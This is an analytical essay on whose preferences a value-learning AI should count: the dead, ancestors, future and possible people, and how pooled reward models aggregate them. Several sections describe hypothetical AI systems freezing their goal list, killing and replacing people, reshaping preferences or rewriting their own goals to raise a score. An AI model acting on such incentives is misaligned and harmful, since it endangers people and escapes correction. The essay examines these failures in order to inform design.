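Partridge and the philosopher Joan Callahan raise a different objection, that an interest has to belong to somebody and cannot outlast that person. After Ida's mother dies, there are still facts about what she wanted, but she is no longer there to have a stake in the house. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* makes the point through grammar, since "to harm" is a transitive verb and needs an object. When Jimmy sells a laundromat after Mrs White's death and squanders the proceeds, he can't be harming her corpse, because a corpse doesn't care what happens to the laundromat.

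The plausible principle, as Heathwood states it, is that a person must exist when they are in a bad state, such as an illness, but need not exist when the event that causes it happens. If a company dumps toxic waste near the future home of a child who will be born in two years, the dumping may harm the child by causing a later illness. Events after a person's death seem to produce no such state.

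The philosopher George Pitcher replied in 1984 that the victim is the person who was once alive. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) sets out Pitcher's argument. Bishop Berkeley had a son, William, who died at fourteen. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made his early death inevitable, and Berkeley died first without knowing. Pitcher thinks that Berkeley, while alive, already had the misfortune of being father to a boy who would die young. William's later death makes this true of Berkeley without causing anything to happen in the past. Similarly, if the world had blown up under Ronald Reagan's successor, that would have made it true during Reagan's term that he was the penultimate president.

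Hauskeller objects that if such things were already true, the future would be fixed, since nothing could then prevent them. This doesn't follow, because a correct prediction on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday doesn't make the rain unavoidable. His second objection is more troubling. Suppose someone's great book disappears after their death, someone else finds a copy two hundred years later, and a thousand years after that everyone has forgotten it again. Pitcher seems committed to calling the author's life bad, then good, then bad. He could answer that the life has one value, fixed by everything that ever happens, and only our knowledge of it changes. But then nobody could ever say how well a life with far-reaching wishes had gone. The mother's note asks for the house to stay in the family without saying for how long, so a system scoring her preference could never produce a final score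 while the house stood.

Dees accepts that Pitcher's account needs no strange kind of causation. The passing years made it true that Shakespeare had been dead for over four centuries, and nobody thinks those years acted on him. But this change did Shakespeare no harm, and Dees thinks Pitcher's side struggles to explain why the change in Berkeley's case is different.

Dees proposes treating a person's life as something like a work of art, which can go on existing and be damaged after its maker has died. When a man took a hammer to Michelangelo's *Pietà* in 1972, he damaged both the sculpture and a project that had mattered greatly to Michelangelo. The damage occurred in 1972 and didn't require any effect on the past. But the victim is harder to identify on this view, because damaging a man's sculpture does not obviously harm the man. Dees would call it an indirect harm to the person, but says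 his main point doesn't depend on this. He bases the duty on respect for what people make of their lives.

Two further replies each require giving up an assumption that sounds obvious. On the first, harm can occur at a time when the person harmed no longer exists. On the second, an event after someone's death can be bad for them even though there is no time at which it is bad for them.

A designer of a value-learning system may not need to choose among these replies, because the date of the harm doesn't affect the total. The designer does need to decide whether to include the mother's preference in the sum. That depends on whether fulfilling a preference has value apart from anyone's experience, and whether it keeps that value when the person who held it no longer exists. The case of the betrayed man gives some support to the first claim. A reasonable person can still reject the second, because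 hardly anyone's intuitions about people who no longer exist are as firm as their intuitions about betrayal.

### Wrongs, promises and wills

Even people who deny posthumous harm often think one can wrong the dead, for example by slandering them or breaking a deathbed promise. Hauskeller says wronging someone is like remembering them, which one can do long after they have gone, while harming them is like kicking them, which requires them to be there. Heathwood lists several reasons to carry out a dead man's wish to be cremated, none of which implies that doing so benefits him. His family may have promised him, he may have a right to decide, or the fact that he wished it may be reason enough.

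Stemplowska develops a version of this in terms of justice. She argues that a just society has to care about people's opportunities to get what they care about, because each person has to work out for themselves what is worth caring about. Suppose someone steals a novelist's manuscript from the publisher. Returning it removes an obstacle to the novelist's project, whether the novelist is alive or dead. Some projects even require their owner's death, as did Chopin's wish to have his heart buried in Warsaw.

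Stemplowska responds to the objection that the dead can't consent to what others do on their behalf. She argues that we ask living people partly because they might change their minds. The dead can't do this, so a goal they had when they died remains theirs. She grants that goals make sense only in a context and that it becomes less certain what a dead person would have wanted as circumstances change. For example, a parent who asked the family to keep a house might not have wanted it kept after a flood made it uninhabitable.

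These are reasons to respect the wish for the sake of the person who had it, but there are also instrumental reasons, which concern the living. Partridge argues that people want to provide for what they care about after they die, and can do so only if they trust their survivors to honour wills and promises. Anyone who breaks such a promise weakens a practice they also rely on. On this account, the family should respect the mother's note partly so that Ida and Tom can expect others to respect their wishes after they die.

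Dees finds this too roundabout. If the dead have no interests, he says, we should teach people to stop trying to project themselves into the future instead of building institutions around an illusion. But a mother who leaves money to her children may be under no illusion that she will benefit, and simply want them to have it. His other objection is stronger. Tyrone, a young man who was unenthusiastic about having children, dies in a car crash, and his mother asks doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can have a grandchild. Almost nobody has expectations about such cases, so overriding his attitude would hardly weaken any practice. If it would still wrong Tyrone, the interests of the living don't explain why.

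The two kinds of reason lead to different rules. A reason to honor a wish for the dead person's own sake holds even if nobody would ever discover the breach, and it gets stronger with each additional dead person who had the same wish. An instrumental reason depends on what living people expect, so it is strong for recent wills and weak for the wishes of someone who died in 1400. Counting a million more forgotten ancestors would barely strengthen it.

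Even if a system gives the preferences of earlier generations no weight in themselves, it can still treat them as evidence about what is worth wanting. Those generations were not obviously less thoughtful than this one, and they may have been right about something people have since forgotten. The system can drop their opinions if they turn out to be poor evidence.

### When the dead outnumber the living

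Counting each dead person's preferences in their own right would add a great many preferences. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says that about 100 billion people have ever lived, of whom 7 billion were then alive. That leaves 93 billion dead, or about 13 for each living person. A system that gave all their preferences full weight might have to reject any social change that enough of them would have strongly opposed.

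Most of what the dead wanted, like Ida's supper in 2016, concerned a time that has passed. Many died as infants and had no views about later centuries. Even someone who disapproved of their neighbours' religion may have had no preference about how strangers would worship seven hundred years later.

The remainder could still be large enough to matter. If all living people want a change equally strongly, the dead outweigh them once about 7.5% of the dead, or one in thirteen, have an equally strong preference against it that could still be frustrated. That doesn't seem impossible for religious observance or burial. Fewer are needed when the living disagree. If the living favour the change by 60 to 40, the majority's lead is 20% of the living, and 1.5% of the dead can cancel it.

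A natural remedy is to let preferences lose weight with time. The following model is a simple illustration and comes from no published source. Give the living a weight of 1, the generation that died most recently a weight of *d*, the one before it *d*², and so on, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. The dead together then weigh

$$d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

times as much as the living. The model assumes that every generation is the same size, that the living form a single generation, and that the line of past generations has no beginning. In a straight conflict, where all the dead want one thing and all the living want the opposite equally strongly, the dead prevail once *d* exceeds one half.

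| Weight kept per generation (*d*) | Weight of the dead, if all object | Weight of the dead, if one in ten objects | First generation to get its way, if all the dead object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.025 | First |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | Second, after a tie |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 | Fourth |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | Seventh |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.9 | Fourteenth |

The last column covers the case where a new preference appears in one generation and everyone born later shares it. Its supporters' preferences still count after they die, so its total weight grows with each generation, and it wins in generation *j* once $d^j$ falls below one half. With *d* at 0.9, six generations in a row fail to get what all of them want, a delay of 150 years at 25 years per generation. This kind of discount can therefore delay a change for longer than any of its supporters will live, but it doesn't block the change permanently.

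The threshold depends on population growth and on how far the living agree. If each generation is one and a half times as large as the last, the dead are relatively fewer and the threshold rises to 0.75. If each is a fifth smaller, it falls to 0.4, so a shrinking population would give its ancestors more power. When generations are equal in size, a *d* below one half protects the living only if they are united. If they favour a change by 60 to 40, unanimous ancestors can block it with any *d* above one sixth.

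The model doesn't explain why weight should fall with time. Dees thinks that a person's stake in later events fades. On this view, Margaret's company will eventually have so little to do with the one she founded that its failure barely affects her life, and the fortunes of her great-great-great-grandchildren won't reflect on her at all. Stemplowska denies that time matters in itself. If we knew the wishes of an eleventh-century murder victim as well as those of a twenty-first-century one, she thinks there would be little reason to favour the more recent victim, apart from any closer connection we have to that crime. She thinks old wishes usually get less attention because people know less about them and can do more for the living than for the dead.

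If ignorance of what the dead wanted is the main reason for discounting their preferences, better records raise *d*. An assistant that stores years of someone's conversations may know what they wanted far better than their grandchildren could from a few letters. A single value of *d* would also be too crude, since a wish to be remembered survives changes of circumstance better than a wish about which crops to plant.

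In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees defends Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between past, present and future people, and argues that the living have an obligation to respect the legacy they inherit. People can meet an obligation like that by looking after a tradition, without adding every ancestor's preferences to the count for each decision.

### Leaving out external preferences

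The problem would disappear if the sum excluded external preferences, which Stemplowska calls impersonal. Dworkin thought a government should aim to make people equal in their own circumstances, not in "the degree to which their differing visions of an ideal world are realized". He also worried about counting some people more than once. If preferences about others count, a child with many devoted relatives gets more than an orphan, and counting dead relatives would widen the gap. Harsanyi, whose theorem supplies the weighted sum, also came to favour excluding external preferences.

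On Hare's broad definition of "external", this exclusion leaves out all the dead, and so sets *d* to zero. It also leaves out much of what living people want. Someone who had spent forty years protecting a rainforest they would never visit would have no more say over it than someone who had never heard of it. This is a serious drawback, since a low *d* would limit the influence of the dead without excluding any preferences of the living.

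Stemplowska argues that the line between personal and impersonal preferences is also hard to draw. Most people would call a wish to achieve something a personal preference. But if a woman raises the money for a forest and others plant it after her death, the forest is partly her achievement, so at least some of her personal preferences can still be satisfied after she dies. Stemplowska adds that a policy preventing everyone from realising any of their deeply held impersonal preferences would need a special justification, even if it harmed nobody.

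For those who share Dworkin's worry, she suggests a narrower rule that excludes only preferences about other people's welfare or resources. People's wishes for their own work and for remembrance would still count. But the ancestor problem would partly return, because the rule would also count a wish that a town should keep its sabbath for ever, which concerns neither welfare nor resources. Millions of the dead may have had a wish like that.

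A system could also filter preferences by content. Stemplowska and Dees both deny that a dead racist's projects have any claim on the living. That seems right, but to apply such a filter, the system needs a moral standard that does not come from adding up preferences. If it takes that standard from current opinion, the living decide which of the dead's dissenting preferences count, so one generation's preferences cannot correct the next generation's mistakes.

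### An expiry date in law

Courts enforce some wishes of the dead and ignore others. Lam, in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, notes that the state won't stop a widow from remarrying, even if she promised her dying husband that she wouldn't. People who run businesses don't feel bound by what the dead founders wanted, either. However, the dead keep extensive rights over their personal wealth.

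The rule against perpetuities puts a time limit on some of those rights. In its traditional common-law form, it strikes down a gift of property unless the question of who gets it is certain to be settled within 21 years after the death of some person who was alive when the gift took effect. Ida's mother could have left the house to Ida for life and then to whichever of Ida's children outlived her, because Ida's death would settle the matter. She could not have left it to the first of her descendants to become a doctor, since that might not happen for two centuries. England now allows a fixed 125 years for most new trusts, and some American states, including South Dakota, have abolished the rule.

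Unlike the discount model, the rule gives a wish full force up to a cutoff and none after it. A value-learning system that applied this pattern to every kind of preference could still give the dead a great deal of power. In the equal-generations model, counting preferences at full weight for just one generation after death gives the dead as much weight as the living, and counting them for three generations gives the dead a three-to-one majority. The law can be this generous because it mostly lets the dead control what they owned and gives them no general say over how everyone else lives.

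Charitable trusts can usually last indefinitely, so they need another way to adapt. William Marsh Rice left money for a free institute in Houston for white students. Dees describes how the trustees of what became Rice University dropped the racial ban because it had become intolerable, and the promise of free tuition because costs had risen so far. Dees thinks they were right to put Rice's broader aim of founding an excellent university ahead of his explicit terms. It is unclear whether Rice, who had been dead for decades, would have agreed to drop the ban.

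## Scoring frustrated preferences and deciding whose are counted

Ida's assistant can keep or sell a house, but it cannot change who belongs to the family. A more powerful system might affect how many people are born, what they are like and when they die. Fehige and Wessels (1998) note in *Preferences* that some actions determine which preferences will exist as well as whether existing ones are fulfilled. Anyone judging such actions has to consider possible preferences too. A rule that works for a fixed group of people can give very bad results when the system can change the group.

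### Choosing who is in the sum

Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, starts from a question that someone had asked on a utilitarian forum three years earlier. If the aim is to make the universe match people's preferences, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences than the universe? He imagines programming a superintelligent AI to maximise the total utility of everyone who ever exists. In symbols, the goal is

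$$U(w) = \sum_{i \in E(w)} u_i(w)$$

where *w* is a complete history of the world, *E(w)* is everyone who exists at some time in that history, and $u_i(w)$ is how much person *i* values it. Since *E(w)* depends on what happens, the AI can raise the total by changing who exists. It might kill everyone now alive and create people whose preferences are easier to satisfy, which philosophers call replacement. It might also persuade people to like the universe as it is.

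Wei Dai then considers a goal that counts only the people alive when the AI makes its decision. If *A(t)* is everyone alive at time *t*, the goal is

$$U'_t(w) = \sum_{i \in A(t)} u_i(w)$$

New people no longer add to the score, so the AI can't make up for killing people by creating others. If it scores outcomes by what people want when it decides, it also gains nothing by changing their minds.

The two goals resemble two versions of utilitarianism that the philosopher Peter Singer distinguished. The "total" version treats adding happy beings as just as good as making existing ones happier, while the "prior existence" version considers only beings who exist already or will exist whatever we do. Singer once suggested using the total version for animals that are not self-conscious and the prior existence version for beings that are. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (Persson,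 1995) reports that Singer later dropped this suggestion.

### How the rule freezes its own list

The second goal is problematic because *A(t)* changes whenever someone is born or dies. Suppose that in 2022 Ida's mother is alive and wants to keep the house with a strength of 6. Tom wants to sell it with a strength of 4, and Ida has no preference. An assistant that counts only living people keeps the house. After the mother dies in 2023, the assistant counts only Tom's preference and sells the house.

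An assistant that could foresee this in 2022 would judge the future sale by the preferences it counts in 2022, and by those the sale is a mistake. It would do better, by its present standard, to switch to a new goal:

$$U''(w) = \sum_{i \in A(T_0)} u_i(w)$$

Here $T_0$ is the moment of the switch, and it never changes. Wei Dai argues that an AI able to reflect on and modify itself would see this immediately. Its goal would then stay consistent, but the people who happened to be alive at $T_0$ would determine the whole future.

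The rule itself produces this lock-in, even if nobody wanted permanent values. The designers may even have chosen the second goal so that the system would keep up with changes in the population. Forbidding the system to rewrite its own goal wouldn't be enough to prevent lock-in, because it could get much the same result by other means. For example, the family's assistant could put the house into an irrevocable trust while the mother was alive.

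Barring great advances in medicine, everyone on the frozen list will be dead within about 120 years. If their preferences lapse at death, the system will then have no preferences to sum and therefore no goal. If their preferences persist, the system will count only the preferences of dead people. In the discount model for past generations, this would mean giving one generation full weight forever and all later generations none.

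### Can the living speak for the future?

The commenter wedrifid accepted Wei Dai's conclusion but denied that it was a problem. Wedrifid argued that many people alive today care about future people, so a system that served only today's preferences would look after future people too. Another commenter went further and said that anything the system ought to consider matters to people now.

This protects future people only in the ways that present people want. A generation leaves its grandchildren plenty of freedom if it wants them to be happy, but not if it wants them to be devout. Wishes about future people are also external preferences, so a designer who excluded external preferences, perhaps to limit the influence of the dead, would remove this protection entirely.

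The reply is more convincing if most people want later generations to decide for themselves, because the frozen list would then include an instruction to stop using it. Another reply under Wei Dai's post suggests that an AI would be unlikely to freeze its goal this way if it modelled people as smarter and closer to who they want to be. That is a reason to use informed preferences, but the outcome would still depend on what the people alive at $T_0$ would want on reflection. If they were intolerant, the system would have no way to correct the result.

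Mitchell Porter, also commenting on the post, finds a mistake in the argument. Wei Dai says the AI would freeze the list because this maximises its "current utility function", but Porter points out that the phrase is ambiguous when the function changes over time. The AI could judge the whole future by today's sum, or it could judge each period by the sum for people alive in that period. By the second standard, freezing the list would be an error that only a badly programmed AI would make.

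Porter is right that a designer could avoid the freeze in this way. However, an AI that judges the year 2100 by the preferences of people alive in 2100 has a reason to make sure those people are easy to satisfy, which brings back the incentive to replace people. The system can gain by changing whose preferences count unless that is settled in advance.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a patch in which the AI would judge its decisions by people's current utilities, ignore any change it made to those utilities, and incur a large penalty for deaths. One reply raised the case of someone frozen cryonically to save their life. A frozen person isn't clearly dead but has no current preferences, so the AI could disregard them. Another reply raised the question of what would stop the AI from immediately changing itself to care only about people's current utilities. Armstrong conceded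 that the patch didn't work as he had hoped, although he thought an earlier version had worked reasonably well for a machine that makes a single decision. Such a machine has no later decisions to control, so it would gain nothing from locking in people's current utilities.

### Two ways to score the same preferences

Once we have decided whose preferences count, we still have to choose how to score them. Let *S* be the total strength of the preferences an option fulfils and *F* the total strength of those it frustrates. One rule scores the option at *S* − *F*. Another counts only frustrated preferences and scores it at −*F*.

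These rules rank options identically if the same preferences exist and count no matter what the system does. In that case *S* + *F* is a constant, *T*, so *S* − *F* equals *T* − 2*F*, and the option with the least frustration scores highest under both rules. The choice of rule therefore made no difference in the house example until the assistant could talk Tom out of wanting to sell. The rules can rank options differently only when a choice adds or removes preferences, as creating and killing people does.

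The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends the second rule in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). He argues that, other things being equal, having a preference that is fulfilled is exactly as good as not having the preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. A fulfilled preference scores zero, and a frustrated one scores below zero.

A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* shows the appeal of scoring only frustrated preferences. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The person will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and will always have plenty of the drug. If fulfilled preferences add to the score, the injection has improved this person's life, because all those strong desires outweigh a milder wish not to be an addict. Yet hardly anyone would welcome the injection. If only frustrated preferences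 affect the score, the morning desires add nothing and the wish not to be an addict counts against the injection.

Singer took a similar position in answer to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. McMahan (2025) reconstructs the exchange in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*. Singer held that a being with no idea of its own future is replaceable, meaning that one may painlessly kill it and create another whose life is at least as good. He thought a person is different because killing them frustrates their wish to go on living. Hart asked why newly created preferences can't outweigh that wish if other people's preferences can.

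Singer replied that creating an unfulfilled preference is like entering a debit in a moral ledger, and fulfilling it only cancels the debit. We don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. Creating new people who get everything they want therefore leaves the balance unchanged, and can't make up for frustrating someone's wish to live.

The ledger also needs a rule for what happens to a person's debits when they die. If the debits remain, killing someone who wants to live leaves a permanent loss, but if death cancels them, killing the person also removes every loss already recorded for them. McMahan touches on this when he says that a frustrated desire would be a permanent privation unless the privation ended when the person stopped having the desire.

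### Replacing ten people with a hundred

A made-up example shows how much depends on that rule. A system can either let ten people live out their lives or painlessly kill them and create a hundred new people. If the ten live, each will have preferences worth 6 fulfilled and preferences worth 1 frustrated. Each new person would have preferences worth 10 fulfilled and none frustrated. Each of the ten has a preference of strength 5 to stay alive, and we assume that killing them frustrates no other preferences.

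| Whose preferences count | Scoring rule | Keep the ten | Replace them, preferences persist | Replace them, preferences lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who ever exists | Fulfilment minus frustration | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Everyone who ever exists | Frustration only | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| Those alive at the decision | Fulfilment minus frustration | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Those alive at the decision | Frustration only | −10 | −50 | 0 |

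When fulfilment counts and the sum includes everyone, replacement wins easily. If the ten wishes to live persist, its score falls by only 50. The number of new people needed for it to win rises from six to eleven, still far fewer than the hundred the system can create. Limiting the sum to people alive at the time of the decision prevents replacement from winning this way, whether or not preferences persist, because the hundred newcomers then contribute nothing.

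Frustration-only scoring favors keeping the ten alive only if their preferences persist after death. In that case, killing them scores −50 and keeping them alive scores −10. If their preferences don't persist, killing them scores 0 and is the better option.

Limiting the list doesn't help here because the newcomers have no frustrated preferences, so they add nothing even when they are counted. The last row of the table is therefore the same as the second. If preferences lapse, the system would gain just as much by killing the ten and creating nobody. Wei Dai's second goal removes the reason to replace people, but under this scoring the system still has a reason to kill them.

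Persistence isn't a complete safeguard either. It protects the ten because their wish to live outweighs the frustrations they face. If each of them faced frustrations worth 6 instead of 1, keeping them alive would score −60 and killing them would still score −50. The system would then kill them, no matter how many of their other preferences would have been fulfilled.

A penalty for each death, like the one Armstrong suggested, has to grow with the number of newcomers. When fulfilment counts, everyone is in the sum and preferences persist, the penalty must exceed 90 points per death to stop the system from replacing the ten people with a hundred, and 990 to stop it from replacing them with a thousand. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post, Christian Szegedy, proposed letting a single killing outweigh any amount of convenience. Nick Tarleton replied that tiny differences in the probability of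 killing someone would then override every other concern. People don't value life that way, since they are willing to drive to the shops despite the small risk of killing someone.

### What frustration-only scoring leaves out

McMahan thinks the debit view faces decisive objections. If fulfilling a desire only ends a privation, getting what one wants never makes life better than neutral. Unless something other than preferences has value, any life with even one lasting frustration is worse than no life, and it would be wrong to have children. An empty world would get the highest possible score, zero, even if nobody had ever wanted it.

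Singer saw the problem and added values that don't depend on preferences, such as pleasure, love and knowledge. These could make it permissible to create people despite the frustrations in their lives. But McMahan argues that if the pleasure in a new life can outweigh that person's own frustrations, the pleasure in enough new lives can outweigh an existing person's frustrated wish to live. An existing person would then be replaceable again, though perhaps only by many new people. Singer could avoid this by giving preferences absolute priority over other values, but then no amount of pleasure could justify a new person's frustrations, and it would again be wrong to have children.

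Giving absolute priority only to the wish to live would rule out replacement while letting pleasure outweigh ordinary disappointments. However, many people die wanting to live longer, and creating such a person would create a frustration that nothing could outweigh.

In an exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He said his point was only that killing someone isn't balanced simply by creating another being whose life will be as good. His point holds in this example if preferences persist. Replacing the ten with ten equally well-off newcomers then scores 50 for the newcomers and −50 for the frustrated wishes to live, a total of 0, compared with 50 for keeping the original ten. If preferences lapse, both options score 50 and nothing counts against the killing. Even if preferences persist, 21 equally well-off newcomers are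 enough to make replacement score higher, at 55 to 50.

McMahan also argues that the debit view treats all desires like thirst. He borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between desires that matter only if the person is going to stay alive and "categorical" desires, such as an ambition, which can give someone a reason to stay alive. People begin life without categorical desires and acquire them as they mature. If acquiring and fulfilling them did people no good, it is hard to see what could be good for anyone on a preference-based theory of well-being. He adds that people benefit from striving for things they don't yet have.

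In Parfit's drug example, a newly created craving seems to add nothing to a life even if it is always fulfilled, whereas the newly acquired ambitions in McMahan's example do seem to add something. Neither scoring rule can match both judgements, because each depends only on a preference's strength and whether it is fulfilled. To match both, a system would have to distinguish kinds of desire, which it couldn't learn to do from strengths alone.

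### Preferences that exist only if the system creates them

Michael St. Jules, whose forum post imagined a pill for abandoning one's career and loved ones, favours a different remedy. On what he calls preference-affecting views, it is good to fulfil preferences but not good in itself to create fulfilled ones. Person-affecting views likewise favour making people happy but not creating happy people. Applying this idea to each preference also covers cases where a person's preferences are replaced during their life. The desires that the pill creates then can't simply compensate for the attachments it destroys.

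Preference-affecting views differ over which preferences count. Some include only preferences that exist now, and others include those that will exist whatever the system does. Both would change the verdict on Aneri, who was choosing between the police and conservation. The values that make police work worth 10 to her will exist only if she joins the police, so both views exclude them and conservation wins by 5 to 3.

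St. Jules prefers views that also give some weight to preferences that depend on the choice, and he acknowledges that some of these views permit replacement. Suppose we judge each outcome by the preferences of the people in it. If Bob lives, his preferences favour his living. If Bob dies and Sally replaces him, the combined preferences in that outcome favour replacement if Sally gains more than Bob loses. The preferences in each outcome then favour the choice that led to it. The same is true of the ten and the hundred if fulfilment counts and preferences persist, since the preferences in the replacement world favour replacement by 950 to 50.

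Someone objected to St. Jules that replacing preferences can be good, as when a child develops new interests. He replied that a child's brain may already determine which activities the child would enjoy. On that account, the new interest reveals a preference the child in some sense already had, so education need not count as replacing preferences. But a system could use the same argument to defend a great deal of influence, by claiming it had discovered what people were already disposed to like.

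Wei Dai looked to the economist Robin Hanson, who tries to take account of everyone's preferences, including those of merely possible people, who could exist but never will. A commenter objected that giving every possible utility function equal weight achieves nothing, because each one is cancelled by its exact opposite. Hanson replied that this leaves the rule unable to decide anything but doesn't make it wrong. The preferences of existing creatures could break the tie by determining which new creatures to create, and the system could then satisfy the new creatures' preferences too.

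Hanson thinks of morality as a deal, in which creatures count because they have something to offer or because others who have something to offer care about them. He also warns that excluding possible creatures could start a slippery slope towards excluding future people, then animals, and eventually everyone except the designers and their friends. But possible people have nothing to offer, so in such a deal they would depend entirely on others' goodwill.

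If the preferences of possible people don't cancel out, they can outweigh those of existing people. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) imagines a system that can use genetics or upbringing to produce people who desperately want to have been born. Counting possible people's preferences seems to require producing as many such people as possible, even if they are no happier than people are today. The being with the strongest preference for existing might not resemble a human at all, and one of niplav's suggestions is an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

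Counting only existing preferences also has a drawback. According to niplav, every stable preference implies a preference for its own continuation, so a system that served only existing preferences would have to stabilise them. This would leave people little room to reflect and grow morally, and it would lock in their preferences even if the system never altered its list of people. However, niplav doesn't expect this to be a practical problem for humans, because their preferences are probably not consistent enough.

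### The price of persistence

If preferences persist at death, then when the ten eventually die of old age, their wishes about their town, their houses and their descendants will persist along with their wish to live. Under frustration-only scoring, each of these wishes adds a loss if the living go against it. The dead therefore have a claim on the living for as long as their wishes can still be frustrated.

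Giving the preferences of the dead less weight works as a compromise only in some cases. In the example, the ten are safe as long as their wishes to live keep more than a fifth of their strength after death, because 50 × 0.2 = 10. In the discount model, a weight below a half keeps the dead from overruling a united living generation, so a weight between a fifth and a half meets both requirements. But when the living are split 60 to 40, the upper limit falls to one sixth, and no weight meets both. The lower limit also rises if the wish to live is weaker or if people face more frustration.

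After a person dies, a designer could instead keep counting their wish to live but stop counting their external preferences. The wish to live mainly concerns the person's own future experiences. Nothing can fulfil it after death, so counting it requires nothing further of the living, unlike counting the mother's note about the house.

The system can gain from someone's death whenever the death makes one of their frustrated preferences lapse. In 2022, Ida's mother wants the house kept with a strength of 6. Suppose her wish to live has a strength of 5 and the family is going to sell the house anyway. If she lives to see the sale, her frustration counts for 6, but if the system kills her first, her wish about the house lapses, leaving only the 5 for her wish to live. To remove this incentive, her wish about the house would also have to persist after her death, and it would then go on counting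 against Ida and Tom.

The designer might count a dead person's external preferences only if the system caused the death. The system would then have a reason to leave sick people untreated. To prevent that, the designer would have to classify every death the system could have prevented as one it caused. If the system could prevent most deaths, the external preferences of most dead people would still count.

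## What a reward model learns from answers pooled across people and years

A designer who has decided which past and posthumous preferences count still has to build that decision into a system that learns from data. Standard reward learning has no step for this. Engineers pool everyone's answers and fit a single set of scores to them, so the fitting procedure combines the preferences by a rule that perhaps nobody chose.

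Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the model's inputs. It includes who is answering, what instructions they were following, whether they were paying attention and when they answered. In the pooled data, these differences show up only in the share of answers favoring each option, so a change of mind looks just like a standing disagreement.

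### How pooling turns into a vote

When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, each option's predicted shares against its rivals add up to the same total as its observed shares. An option with a higher score has better predicted chances against its rivals, and so a higher total. Ranking the options by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how often, on average, people pick them over the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is the order given by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule:

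$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here *A* is the set of options and *p(a, b)* is the share of answers that pick *a* over *b*, with *p(a, a)* set to one half. The proof assumes unlimited data that cover every pair of options equally often.

One of their examples fits the house if ten relatives each rank three options.

| Relatives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
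| 6 | Sell | Let to tenants | Keep empty |
| 3 | Let to tenants | Keep empty | Sell |
| 1 | Keep empty | Let to tenants | Sell |

Selling is the majority's first choice and beats each alternative by 6 to 4. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57. Letting loses to selling but beats keeping by 9 to 1, so it has the highest Borda count, at (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3, or 0.60. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives letting a score of 1.17, selling 1.03 and keeping 0. The model then predicts that 54% of answers comparing letting with selling will favour letting, although 60% of such answers in its training data favour selling.

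In the original example, the option that corresponds to selling also has by far the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 and 2, so the pooled model goes against both the majority and the average. There is some case for letting, since it is the only option that nobody ranks last. But it wins only because the relatives were also asked about keeping the house empty, which only one of them wants. Selling would also win if two of the six who want to sell pretended to prefer keeping to letting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same kind of incentive to misreport.

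According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the match with Borda is exact only with infinitely many comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets are sparse, and real reward models have to generalise across prompts, which makes it harder to tell what rule they follow.

Pooling does little harm when the hidden context is noise that disturbs every option's value independently and in the same way, because the learned order then generally agrees with average utility. Occasional carelessness may be like this, but a change of mind isn't, because it raises one option and lowers another in every later answer.

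### Recovering how strongly people feel

A choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose selling is worth 0 to everyone. In one family, keeping the house is worth 3 to half the relatives and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another family, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. If people always pick what they prefer, both families split evenly, so no method can tell from their choices, however many it has, which family should keep its house. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that comparisons don't in general reveal average utility.

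They also describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The few users who need the grants lose far more than the others gain. A system that took into account how strongly users feel would do better in this case, though it would also give more influence to people with extreme views.

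Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness ratings. With the two combined, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed a conflict that nobody had labelled. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new method did so for 32%, but judging each reply by the low end of its range cut the rate to 13%.

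That caution is better suited to avoiding harmful replies than to handling old preferences. The researchers used the lowest 1% of each range, so in a dataset spanning generations, a small group of people who have since died could in effect block any change they would have hated. A wide range also doesn't show whether the answers differ between people or between years.

Asking each person the same question several times can help, because people with strong preferences answer more consistently. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers this approach because a single comparison per user can't recover the average preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices also can't identify the mix of types of people who made them, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers to do so.

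Response times may make the extra questions unnecessary, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe quick decisions as random walks. The difference in utility pushes the walk towards one option, and the person answers when the walk reaches a boundary. This push is the "drift", which is unrelated to preference drift. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

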